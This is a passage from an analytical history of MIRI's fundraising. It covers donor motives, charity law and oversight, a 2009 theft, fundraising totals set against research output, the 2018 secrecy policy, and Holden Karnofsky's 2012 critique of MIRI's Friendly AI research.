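The forum did allow dissent. In the 2010–11 thread, one participant said they respected MIRI's staff but were not donating. Judging by its output so far, they thought its approach was probably not useful for building safe AI, and they preferred to keep their money invested until they knew more. LessWrong readers also debated *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attacked MIRI's central argument. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical case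 for it. Brandon Reinhart, who published a study of MIRI's accounts in 2011, linked to Yudkowsky's essay on cooperation, so the essay's call to speak up encouraged at least one person to investigate MIRI as well as praise it.

Loyalty to the community could also draw money away from theory. In *List of Donors, Fall 2011*, a thread that Mass_Driver (2011) started, one donor couldn't yet think of MIRI as a charity and gave mainly to keep LessWrong going. This donor planned to support a separate organisation instead if MIRI moved its rationality work there, which it did the next year. During the winter 2012 fundraiser, Yudkowsky guessed that an extra dollar would do somewhat more good at the new organisation, but said he was close to tossing a coin. Luke Muehlhauser told donors to choose whichever excited them more. One reader gave $1,000 to the new organisation, while another, who was excited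 about MIRI's move to research, sent MIRI $20,000.

Donors who cared mainly about the community could now give elsewhere. Yet MIRI raised more in 2013, the year after the split, than in any earlier year. Some people may have kept giving out of habit, or because they still saw MIRI as the community's own charity, but they no longer had to fund mathematics to support the community.

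## The absence of anyone obliged to check

A company that sells something useless loses its customers, and a government agency that funds useless research may have to explain itself to legislators, but a charity can carry on as long as some people want to give to it. Perhaps MIRI's donors kept funding theory simply because nobody had to check whether it was working.

### What the law requires

Under American law, the manager of a pension fund has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit, so they can't invest the savings on a hunch. Programmers who give MIRI $1,000 from their salaries have no such duty because they are spending their own money, and they don't have to read a paper, compare charities or give a reason.

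Taxpayers may bear part of the cost. In the early 2010s, a donor in the 28 percent federal tax bracket who itemised deductions saved $280 in tax by giving $1,000. The donor needed little more than a receipt from a recognised charity to claim the deduction. For gifts of cryptocurrency worth more than $5,000, the Internal Revenue Service also expects an independent appraisal, but the appraiser values the currency, not the research it will fund.

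Once MIRI receives a donation, its directors owe duties to MIRI. Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code, which is fairly typical of state law, requires directors to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the charity's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. They may rely on staff and experts. A director who sincerely thinks decision theory matters, questions the researchers and approves their budget has probably met this standard, even if the research turns out to be worthless.

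State attorneys general enforce these duties. Section 12598 of the California Government Code makes the Attorney General primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. In *Attorney General Bonta Releases Updated Guide for Charities*, the office promised to keep pursuing people who divert donations for personal use or defraud donors in other ways.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported on a state's case against the officers and directors of ZeroDivide, a grantmaker that misused more than $600,000 from the Ford Foundation and other funders. According to the complaint, ZeroDivide spent restricted gifts on staff pay and on programmes the donors had expressly not wanted to fund, and board members knew about the problems but did nothing. If ZeroDivide had spent the money as promised and achieved nothing, the state would have had no such case.

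Donors can seldom sue over the misuse of their gifts. Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, the charity, its directors and officers, the Attorney General, or someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets can sue, but an ordinary donor cannot. A donor who attaches conditions to a gift may be able to. In 2005 a California appeals court let the donor of a $1 million medical professorship sue over its terms because the court regarded the gift as a contract.

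The anonymous donor who limited how fast MIRI could spend the 2021 cryptocurrency gift may therefore have had a right to enforce that limit. A condition that MIRI's theorems must reduce the risk from AI would be much harder to enforce, since no court could tell whether MIRI had met it.

### Foundations and donor-advised funds

Rich donors often give through an institution, which brings more rules. A private foundation, such as the Thiel Foundation, usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Under the federal tax code, it must pay out roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year and may not do business with its insiders. Before giving to an organisation that isn't a public charity, it generally has to look into the recipient and get a written agreement on how the money will be used, and afterwards it has to collect reports.

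MIRI is a public charity, so the Thiel Foundation could give to it without taking these extra steps. Even where the steps apply, they are meant to confirm that the recipient spent the grant on the agreed purpose, so a foundation that funds work on logical uncertainty has to check whether the recipient did the work, but not whether it was worth doing.

To remain a public charity under the usual test, an organisation must get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Each individual's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the total. If a charity raises $5 million over those five years, it needs about $1.67 million of public support, and only the first $100,000 from any one person counts towards it. MIRI therefore had a legal reason to want many donors as well as a few rich ones. But the test measures how widely a charity raises its money, so donors can help it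 pass without reading any of its proofs.

A donor-advised fund is simpler than a foundation: it is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants years later, because federal law sets no minimum payout. The sponsor owns the money and must make sure it goes to a charitable purpose and doesn't buy the donor personal benefits. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that the sponsor doesn't have to follow the donor's wishes, though it often does.

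Muehlhauser was answering Karnofsky, who had suggested such a fund as an alternative to MIRI. Donors who used one would still have had to decide for themselves which research deserved funding.

### Trust and freedom

The legal concern with misused money fits an influential theory of why nonprofits exist. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits arise where buyers can't judge what they are getting. Someone who pays to send food to a hungry family abroad will probably never find out whether it arrived. A for-profit firm could deliver half the food and keep the rest of the money for its owners. A nonprofit can pay reasonable salaries but can't distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating and donors have more reason to trust them.

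Hansmann called the buyer's problem contract failure. Replying to a critic, Hansmann (1981) stressed that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that mainly sell services, such as nursing homes and summer camps, than for those that depend on donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the Michigan Law Review, argued for limiting the idea to donors. MIRI's supporters fit either version because they were paying for a benefit to humanity that they couldn't inspect.

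However, a ban on distributing profits only protects against greed, which wasn't the main danger at MIRI. Some scholars doubt that the ban even makes nonprofits more honest. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms, and that Hansmann's followers are wrong to compare what nonprofit and firm managers would personally gain by cheating.

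The political philosopher Rob Reich thinks that freedom from accountability makes private philanthropy dangerous but also makes its best use possible. In *Just Giving* (2018), he notes that a large foundation has no customers who can leave and no voters who can remove its leaders, even though taxpayers subsidise it. Its founder can use it to turn private opinions into public policy. But a foundation can also pay for experiments that take decades, while companies usually want a return sooner and politicians have to face the next election.

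MIRI's early work fits this defence well. In 2005, few companies or agencies would have paid a man without a degree to study how to control machines that didn't exist. Private donors could fund him, and governments later began to worry about the same problem. Reich's fear of private power applies less to someone giving $1,000 than to a billionaire's foundation.

But Reich's defence relies on the public eventually seeing how an experiment turned out. A foundation might pay for a new kind of school, and voters could look at the results and decide whether they want more. With alignment theory, it is unclear when the experiment ends or what would count as failure. The freedom to experiment was a good reason to let MIRI start its research, but a weaker reason to keep funding it in the fifteenth year without an outside opinion of what the researchers had learned.

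### Brandon Reinhart reads the accounts

In the spring of 2011, Brandon Reinhart did some of the checking himself. He had no connection with MIRI and had never given to it, though he had just pledged to pay for someone to attend its rationality camp. While considering whether to give more, he downloaded MIRI's public tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. He published the results on LessWrong as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011).

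Reinhart found that MIRI had run a surplus in every year except 2008 and that its Singularity Summit made money in 2010. He had expected both to lose money. Yudkowsky earned somewhat more than the figure of about $70,000 that Reinhart had guessed. Gifts had grown since 2006, but a few people gave most of the money, whereas Reinhart had expected most of MIRI's income to come from small gifts. In 2007, for example, Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. MIRI's reserves would not have covered a year's spending, so it would have had to cut back if its large donors had left.

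He also found that the opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 lower than it should have been. He attributed this to expenses missing from part of the previous return, and he concluded from later returns that no money had disappeared.

In an early draft, Reinhart misread one line as a bonus of $83,934 to Yudkowsky for finishing the Sequences. A past donor called this the worst thing they had ever learned about MIRI. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary. Reinhart then realised that he had counted some money twice, and apologised. Another reader, who had wrongly assumed that MIRI paid high salaries, gave $10 partly to punish themselves. The readers could settle the matter quickly because they were all looking at the same form, but they had no comparable document for judging whether a theorem mattered.

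Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged. He thought MIRI used its money efficiently, and he valued the Summit for making the public and researchers more willing to take the subject seriously. But he put off judging the research itself. He wanted to know whether MIRI had a plan for tackling its research problems, and asked, "How will donors verify the value of SIAI core research work in coming years?"

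Reinhart worked carefully and published his work so that others could correct it. It also shows how much a conscientious donor could learn from public documents. He was already worried about human extinction when he began, and he donated once the finances looked sound, although he still had no answer to his question about the research.

Even MIRI's management looked better from the outside. Muehlhauser started there as an intern in April 2011, at about the time Reinhart was reading the returns. He later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see how MIRI was run. It had no strategic plan and no working donor database, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Muehlhauser was in charge by the time he wrote this and wanted to show how much had improved, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier problems. Still, his admissions were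 specific and embarrassing, and a donor couldn't have learned any of them from a tax return.

### The theft

The returns did reveal that someone had stolen $118,803 from MIRI in 2009. Karnofsky compared the theft with MIRI's budget of $541,080 for the year in his 2012 critique, in a part that a LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. The loss equaled 22 percent of that budget, or more than three years of Anna Salamon's salary. Karnofsky called the theft a "major failure of hiring and/or internal controls" and complained that he had seen no satisfactory public explanation from MIRI.

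An early police notice put the loss at only $51,000, so its full size may have taken time to emerge. According to a comment on Reinhart's study, MIRI pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. Muehlhauser wrote in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that two former employees were responsible. By then, MIRI had won judgments requiring them to repay everything but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

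MIRI also changed how it monitored its money. It merged its accounts so that there were fewer to track, and at least three staff members checked them regularly, as did the treasurer, who was neither an employee nor a director. The commenter on Reinhart's study added that directors could now view the accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings.

MIRI did not have to get an outside audit, because California requires one only when a charity's annual revenue reaches $2 million, and MIRI's was still below that. One LessWrong reader said that a friend studying accounting would never give to an unaudited charity. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI couldn't afford an audit yet, and offered to let donors earmark gifts to pay for one. An audit would have checked whether MIRI's accounts were accurate, but not whether it was working on the right problems.

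The theft of $118,803 led to a police investigation, a court case and new procedures. If MIRI had instead spent that money on research that produced nothing useful, it would have listed the money on its tax return as an ordinary programme expense. Nobody would have had to report the failure or change anything because of it.

The board also changed a great deal after the theft. By 2011, according to the same commenter, three major recent donors sat on it with Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar. As directors, they had a legal duty to look after MIRI that they hadn't had as donors, so a few of MIRI's donors were obliged to check. But they had given large sums because they believed in the work, and the duty to make reasonable inquiries didn't require them to hire a sceptic and gave them more reason to look at the bank statements than to reconsider agent foundations.

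MIRI could decide how much to tell donors about its research because they had no right to demand information. Someone involved in reporting the theft said that the board had expected criticism but disclosed it anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty. Another participant in the discussion worried that detailed reports put supporters off, because every extra statement gives them something else to disagree with. If that is right, a charity that depends on goodwill may raise more money by saying less, and losing donors after an honest report would make it less likely to publish another.

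### What the missing duty explains

The lack of a duty to check doesn't give anyone a reason to donate, so something else must have drawn donors to alignment theory. Individual Americans gave more than $200 billion to charity in 2012, according to the annual Giving USA estimates, and the same freedom applied to nearly all of it. A programmer who didn't have to justify a gift to MIRI didn't have to justify giving to an opera house or keeping the money either.

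The lack of any duty to check can explain why so many years passed without anything forcing a review. Donors could have organised one, but few had much reason to pay for it. Suppose 500 people each give $1,000, and a proper review of the research would cost $20,000 and have a 10 percent chance of leading them to a charity that does twice as much good with their money. The review is worth 10 percent of $500,000, or $50,000, to the whole group, so they should buy it. But it is worth only $100 to a donor thinking just about their own gift. Donors who care about how well everyone's money is spent would want the review too, but they would have to find others to share the cost.

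By the same calculation, however, someone giving $250,000 would gain $25,000 from the review and could sensibly pay for it alone. The lack of a duty to check therefore explains the behaviour of MIRI's many small donors better than that of the few who provided most of the money.

Several donors looked into MIRI without having to. Jaan Tallinn looked for rebuttals, Owen Cotton-Barratt talked with the researchers for years, and Open Philanthropy commissioned a review before its first grant. All three gave, so a legal duty to investigate would probably have made little difference to donors like these. It would have mattered more if it had required an opinion from people who could follow the mathematics and didn't already share MIRI's premises.

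Karnofsky thought that nonprofits in general, not just MIRI, lack the feedback that helps people succeed elsewhere. He considered this one of their main obstacles and thought a good nonprofit has to create its own feedback. Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI should test itself wherever it could, but said this was hard for research about events perhaps 30 years away. He also conceded that the Future of Humanity Institute, which faced the same difficulty, had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards.

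MIRI did begin to seek more of this scrutiny. In 2012, Muehlhauser expected it to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than in all its previous years combined. No regulator had asked for these papers, and donors had no legal power to demand them. Dissatisfied donors could put pressure on MIRI mainly by giving less.

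## Whether giving followed results

If donors cared about results, MIRI's fundraising record should show that donations responded to them. The five explanations for why they gave imply different responses to good and bad news.

| Explanation | Results appear | Research becomes secret | A programme fails | The mission changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Give more if success looks likelier | Give less, unless there is another way to judge the work | Give less | Compare the new plan with other charities |
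| Shared beliefs | Little change | Little change, since some ideas may be dangerous | Little change, since the problem is hard | Keep giving if the danger is the same |
| Trust in Yudkowsky | Little change | Keep giving | Keep giving if he still has hope | Follow him |
| Community identity | Little change | Keep giving | Perhaps give more, out of loyalty | Keep giving while friends do |
| Nobody obliged to check | Few donors notice | Few donors object | Nobody organises a review | Nobody organises a review |

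Only donors who gave because of expected value should respond strongly to both results and failures. Steady giving would therefore count against expected value as the explanation, but it wouldn't show which of the other explanations was right. MIRI's published totals include grants from institutions, which pay staff to make these judgements, so those grants have to be subtracted to measure individual giving.

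### Good years for research and good years for money

Karnofsky published his critique in 2012, and the next year was MIRI's best so far. MIRI reported that donations from March 2013 to February 2014 were about 75 percent higher than in the previous twelve months. None of the money came from grants. Peter Thiel gave $250,000, Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000, and other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. Jed McCaleb made the largest gift, which MIRI valued at $525,000.

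Without McCaleb, the increase would have been less than 20 percent. That figure is rough, because some donors had switched to the new organisation that took over the rationality training, while people who used to buy tickets to MIRI's conferences may have started donating instead. The critique doesn't seem to have driven many donors away.

MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave. Of the 35 or so who replied, nearly all mentioned the importance of the mission, and about half also mentioned excitement about the new technical research and its results. This is the best direct evidence that results mattered to some donors, though they were answering the charity they supported, and MIRI didn't ask people who had stopped giving. Twenty-five of the respondents had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's forum posts or his Harry Potter fan fiction.

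Matching also helped. Donors completed that winter's challenge three weeks early, which MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) credited to a special offer of $3 for every $1 from "new large donors", those reaching $5,000 for the first time. Ten such donors gave, an unusually high number.

The autumn of 2016 was a better test of whether results brought in money. MIRI had just released the logical induction paper and listed it first among the recent developments in its fundraising appeal, which opened on 16 September. The appeal raised $589,248 from 251 donors, short of its $750,000 target. That was slightly less money from slightly fewer donors than in the summer 2015 campaign, which raised $631,957 from 263 donors.

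The shortfall had other causes. MIRI guessed in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that more donors than expected were waiting until December to decide, and gifts in November and December made up the difference. MIRI also knew beforehand that a few regular donors would give less than usual. The theorem may have persuaded some people to give, but not enough to show in the fundraising totals.

During the cryptocurrency boom of 2017, MIRI's income rose to $5,849,500, more than two and a half times the 2016 figure, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). About 42 percent of that income was in cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of Ethereum, and Vitalik Buterin gave $764,970. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and three professional poker players gave $295,899 through a matching challenge. These four contributions made up more than half of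 MIRI's income that year, excluding grants.

The table shows the money alongside the grades MIRI gave its own public research each year, from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The grades cover three parts of agent foundations: decision theory, world-models (which includes logical induction), and delegation, or how an agent can safely hand a task to another agent. The money figures are approximate, and are MIRI's totals, including those in its review of 2018 (MIRI 2019), minus the main grants and the cryptocurrency.

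| Year | Decision theory | World-models | Delegation | Grants | Other gifts | Other gifts without cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 5 | 3 | $0.2M | $1.4M | – |
| 2016 | 3 | 5 | 4 | $0.5M | $1.8M | – |
| 2017 | 3 | 2 | 4 | $1.5M | $4.4M | $1.9M |
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $1.9M | $3.2M | $2.0M |

By these grades, 2016 was the best year for research and 2018 the worst, yet donors gave far more in 2018. Cryptocurrency accounts for most of the difference. Without it, gifts were almost the same in 2017 and 2018, even though the grades fell in all three areas.

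The comparison is a little unfair to donors, who had to give before they could see the grades. MIRI also warned that the 2018 grades covered only published work and were a poor guide to its overall progress. Still, supporters gave most of a year's money without waiting to read how the previous year had gone. MIRI published its review of 2017 on 28 November 2018, and by 25 November it had raised about $4.3 million for 2018, according to its appeal that winter, MIRI (2018).

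Donors also gave when MIRI suggested that it needed the money less. In its winter 2017 appeal, MIRI (2017) said that its stronger reserves might make this a better year than usual for long-time supporters to consider other projects, though it knew of none that it thought were better value. The campaign raised $2,504,625, twice its highest target. A donor who cared about the effect of the next dollar might have given elsewhere, but one who had just made a fortune in cryptocurrency could easily fund both MIRI and other projects.

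Donors to other charities don't always respond to evidence either. The economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood ran an experiment using letters from the aid charity Freedom from Hunger to its past donors. Every letter told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some also described scientific research on how well its programme worked. On average, including the research did not change how many people gave or how much. Among recent donors, however, it made those with a history of larger gifts more likely to give, while those who usually gave small amounts gave less. Karlan and Wood suggested that the larger donors cared more about what their money achieved, and that for the others the evidence may have spoiled the emotional appeal of the story.

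MIRI's 2013 survey fits this pattern, since it covered only larger donors and half of them mentioned results. But Freedom from Hunger could show donors measurements of what it had done for people, while MIRI had nothing comparable to show, even to donors who wanted to respond to evidence.

### When the research became secret

In November 2018, MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares said that MIRI was in a hurry, that its researchers could work faster if they didn't have to justify half-formed ideas to a wide audience, and that few machine-learning researchers had any use for those ideas.

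Soares also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help other people build more powerful AI. Some ideas carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower limit, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the computer any faster. Probability theory, by contrast, can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of idea MIRI's work would turn out to be. MIRI's researchers had also reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private.

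Soares expected the secrecy policy to make fundraising harder, because prospective donors would have more trouble judging whether the work was worth supporting. Drawbacks like this one had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, partly because donors had given generously in 2017, and this helped make the policy possible.

The policy can be treated as a natural experiment because MIRI opened its winter fundraiser within days of announcing it. When the campaign closed, its page showed $946,981 from 345 donors. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) revised this to $951,817 from 348. The previous winter's campaign had 358 donors, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The amount raised fell by 62 percent between the two campaigns, with only 3 percent fewer donors.

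If secrecy had put off ordinary donors, we would expect far fewer of them to have given. A more obvious cause of the fall in the amount raised is the steep drop in cryptocurrency prices from their December 2017 peak. Holders of cryptocurrency provided only about 6 percent of the money in the 2018 campaign.

However, matching funds made up about 37 percent of the total, and one of the matching schemes may have inflated the number of donors. WeTrust, which ran a matching campaign in ether, divided its pool largely according to how many different people gave to each charity. The minimum gift, 0.1 ether, could attract a match of 450 percent. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and took more than 91 percent of the pool. Some of those 64 people may have made a tiny gift only because of the match.

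Other supporters got up early for Facebook's Giving Tuesday match, which opened at 5 a.m. Eastern time. The $7 million pool ran out in about 16 seconds, but by then 11 of MIRI's donors had made 20 donations worth $40,072. The new policy probably hadn't troubled these donors much.

MIRI had 637 contributors in 2018, about 15 percent fewer than the 745 it had in 2017. The number of new donors fell by 27 percent, while the number of returning donors kept growing. Secrecy could well have this effect, since newcomers depend more on published work than people who already know and trust the researchers. The announcement came near the end of the year, but MIRI had been withholding more of its results since early 2017, so newcomers already had less to read. The end of the cryptocurrency boom could also explain why fewer of them gave.

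The policy changed the mind of at least one donor. Larks, who had supported MIRI for many years, published a long annual review for other donors that compared the output of AI safety organisations with their budgets. In the 2018 review, Larks wrote the decision in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. According to the decoded text, Larks had given consistently because MIRI's work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but could not in good faith do so that year because of the lack of disclosure. Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves.

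Larks gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI and had friends there, so loyalty to the community should have been a strong reason to keep giving, but Larks reacted as the expected-value explanation predicts. However, hardly any donors read the research closely enough to write such a review, and most of the others had less to lose when MIRI stopped publishing.

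In the winter of 2019, at the end of the policy's first full year, MIRI asked for $1 million (MIRI, 2019) and received less than it had expected. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists MIRI's bigger budget among the explanations, since it may have led some donors to think their next dollar would do less good there than before. MIRI also said that one to four large donors, many of whom did not give regularly, strongly affected the total each year. Nobody gave more than $100,000 in this fundraiser.

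A few large, irregular donors can hide a change in how the other donors give. For example, a charity might have 300 regular donors who give $2,000 a year each, and four rich ones who each toss a coin every year to decide whether to give $250,000. The annual total will be anywhere from $600,000 to $1.6 million, and in one year out of eight it will be at one of those extremes. If a tenth of the regular donors left because of a new policy, the charity would lose $60,000 a year, and nobody could see the loss in the annual total.

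Gifts fell sharply by 2020. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), contributors other than its two main institutional funders had given about $1.1 million by 21 December, roughly a third of the equivalent figure for 2018. The secrecy policy could have caused some of this, but MIRI also didn't hold a winter fundraiser in 2020. Excluding cryptocurrency, donors gave about $2 million in 2018, about $900,000 of it during the winter campaign. The remaining $1.1 million is almost exactly the 2020 figure. Some of the campaign's donors would presumably have given anyway, so secrecy may still have reduced giving, but the fall isn't good evidence that it did.

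### A failed programme and two record gifts

MIRI had started its secret research in 2017, hoping to find new foundations for AI systems that would be easier to align than those trained by today's standard methods. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong.

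Outsiders hadn't seen the work, so they had to take MIRI's word for the failure, as they had for the progress. MIRI could have said much less. It told donors it would wait to make its case to them until its plans were more solid, so it didn't run a fundraiser. Skipping the fundraiser was easier in a year when MIRI had received more than $5 million in grants, mostly from Open Philanthropy.

In May 2021, five months after this statement, MIRI announced the two largest individual donations in its history. An anonymous long-time supporter gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million, and Buterin gave about $4.3 million in ether. Together, the gifts exceeded everything MIRI had raised in 2016, 2017 and 2018, including grants. The anonymous donor limited how much of the gift MIRI could spend each year but did not make any of it depend on results.

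MIRI announced the gifts without giving the donors' reasons. The donors may have admired MIRI's honesty, or thought that a group looking for a new direction needed money more than one with a settled plan. Or they may not have been thinking about the failed programme, since MIRI was still publishing theory. The same announcement introduced a new result by Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction.

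Ether was also worth several times more in May 2021 than in December 2020. A donor who always gives 2 percent of their holdings will give five times as much when the price rises fivefold, without having learned anything new about the research. The price can explain why the gifts were so large, but not why these donors chose MIRI, which they had not ruled out despite bad news about research.

Other donors may have reacted differently. MIRI lists supporters who have given at least $5,000 in total, and separates those who have given at least $500 in the past five years from those who have not. In April 2026, that period covered nearly all the time since the 2020 statement. Of about 170 individuals and couples on the list, about 70 had given at least $500 in that period and about 100 had not. The second group included Brandon Reinhart, who had studied MIRI's accounts in 2011 and gone on to give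 a total of $50,050, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who had given $25,010.

Some of these 100 people had stopped giving long before 2020, and MIRI didn't ask for donations for most of the five years, so the drop doesn't show that they all left because the programme failed. Still, many of the people who had funded its theory were no longer funding the work that followed, while two donors had given enough to replace all of their donations several times over.

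### Asking donors to pay for publicity

In 2024, MIRI didn't know who would fund its new work warning the world about AI. In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, Vermeer (2024) asked for donations and for potential donors' thoughts, which would help MIRI judge how far it could expand. One reader replied that the update gave barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other organisations working on AI risk.

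In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It wanted $6 million, mainly for public communication and policy work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had promised to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI said it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

According to MIRI, donors gave $1,802,437. With the full match, the campaign raised $3.4 million, or about 57 percent of its target. There were about 350 donors, almost the same number as in 2017 and 2018, but they were largely different people. Some 195 were giving for the first time, and only 155 had given before, so even if all of those had taken part in the 2018 campaign, fewer than half of its donors came back. (MIRI counts everyone who gives anonymously as one donor, so the real number may be a little higher.)

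Any charity loses donors over seven years, and donors who believed in agent foundations had a good reason to leave MIRI. The returning donors provided 62 percent of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, compared with about $3,500 for new donors. They may have trusted Yudkowsky or felt loyal to MIRI, but they could also have given up on theory themselves and decided that publicity was now the best use of their money. The new donors can't have been giving out of habit. Many had probably heard of MIRI because of its book, or because far more people had begun to worry about AI.

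MIRI described the 2025 campaign as its largest ever, but this was because of the match. Excluding matching funds, donors gave $1.8 million in 2025, compared with about $2.2 million in 2017, when a matching challenge added $300,000. Donors in 2025 had reasons to hold back that were unrelated to the mission. MIRI still expected to have $10 million in reserve at the end of the year, and cryptocurrency prices were down again.

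The timing of the gifts also reflects deadlines more than the work. Donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. Many were hurrying to secure the rest of the match, and American donors also had to give by 31 December to deduct the gift from that year's taxes.

Donors still had to rely heavily on MIRI's judgement about publicity, though publicity was supposed to be easier to evaluate than theory. In a discussion of the appeal, MIRI (2025) told a potential donor that it couldn't offer comparisons that would help an outsider evaluate its future projects, because it intended to try things it hadn't tried before. The best it could suggest was to look at how it had handled the book.

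MIRI had said the fundraiser would be especially important for informing its plans, and it expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the money it hadn't raised. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, gave $10 million. These two donors gave about seven times as much as the other 350 combined, so MIRI could go ahead with hiring regardless of what the 350 thought of its new direction.

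## Whether professional funders decided differently

Professional funders who examined MIRI's work did not always refuse to fund it, so a lack of checking may not fully explain why individuals gave to alignment theory. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, declined to recommend MIRI in 2012. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, organised a long technical review in 2016 and had strong reservations about the research, but still gave MIRI $500,000. Holden Karnofsky was involved in both decisions.

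### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, and Karnofsky had spent more time on it than anyone else there. He mainly criticized the theory of Friendly AI, which was supposed to let someone give a superhuman machine goals it could safely pursue.

He asked readers to imagine that MIRI had built such a machine, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. Cryptographers often prove that a system is secure, then find that the proof was wrong or that their definition of security left something out. A machine could also have the right goals but mistaken beliefs about the world. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and the first real test of this one would come only when the machine was already running.

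Karnofsky thought AI would be safer if it were built as what he called a tool, rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would choose the route and then drive the car. Nearly all software worked as a tool, and he saw no reason why a very capable AI could not do the same. People could then use it to help design anything more ambitious. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, so he thought it was steering people towards the more dangerous design.

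He also doubted that the theory would matter by the time anyone could use it. If powerful specialised tools came first, they might change the world so much that earlier work on Friendly AI would be useless. Making a system work might also make it safe, since programmers could judge the intelligence of an assistant such as Apple's Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that MIRI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

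Besides the theft and MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements, Karnofsky was concerned that MIRI published little for its size and that its core staff seemed busier with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with theory. Its goals, such as "publish more papers", were too vague for anyone to tell whether it had missed them. He suspected that MIRI's faith in its own rationality led it to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning. It might also be hiring, and listening to, mainly people who shared its preconceptions. If so, its staff were self-selected in the same way as its donors.

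He concluded that withholding money would probably help MIRI's mission more than donating would, partly because it would give MIRI a reason to improve. He didn't want to take this to an extreme, and thought the case for MIRI having some money was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and MIRI sent about 14,000.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. He listed 18 improvements that MIRI had made since September 2011, including monthly progress reports, staff work logs and a list of its research problems. He said several of them were standard advice from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

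MIRI conceded much less on the theory. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued that tools have hidden dangers too, and that recognising them takes the same expertise as designing a safe agent. They added that agents are more useful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might not. Muehlhauser responded to the concern that the theory would become obsolete by saying that MIRI wanted to train specialists who could judge which research would still be useful as AI changed.

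Karnofsky replied that this made MIRI harder to assess. Donors can check whether a group with a narrow task delivers what it said it would. They have less evidence for judging a group that promises to help with the whole problem, so he thought such a group needed a more impressive record before they trusted it.

Both sides were partly right about tools. The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of programs that answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies have also turned them into agents that act on their own, for the reason Muehlhauser gave, and neither development required MIRI's theory.

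### The 2016 review

Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI. In a conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, which include disasters short of extinction. Open Philanthropy later made AI one of its focus areas, and it credits informal conversations with MIRI as part of the reason. By 2016 it had to decide whether to fund MIRI.

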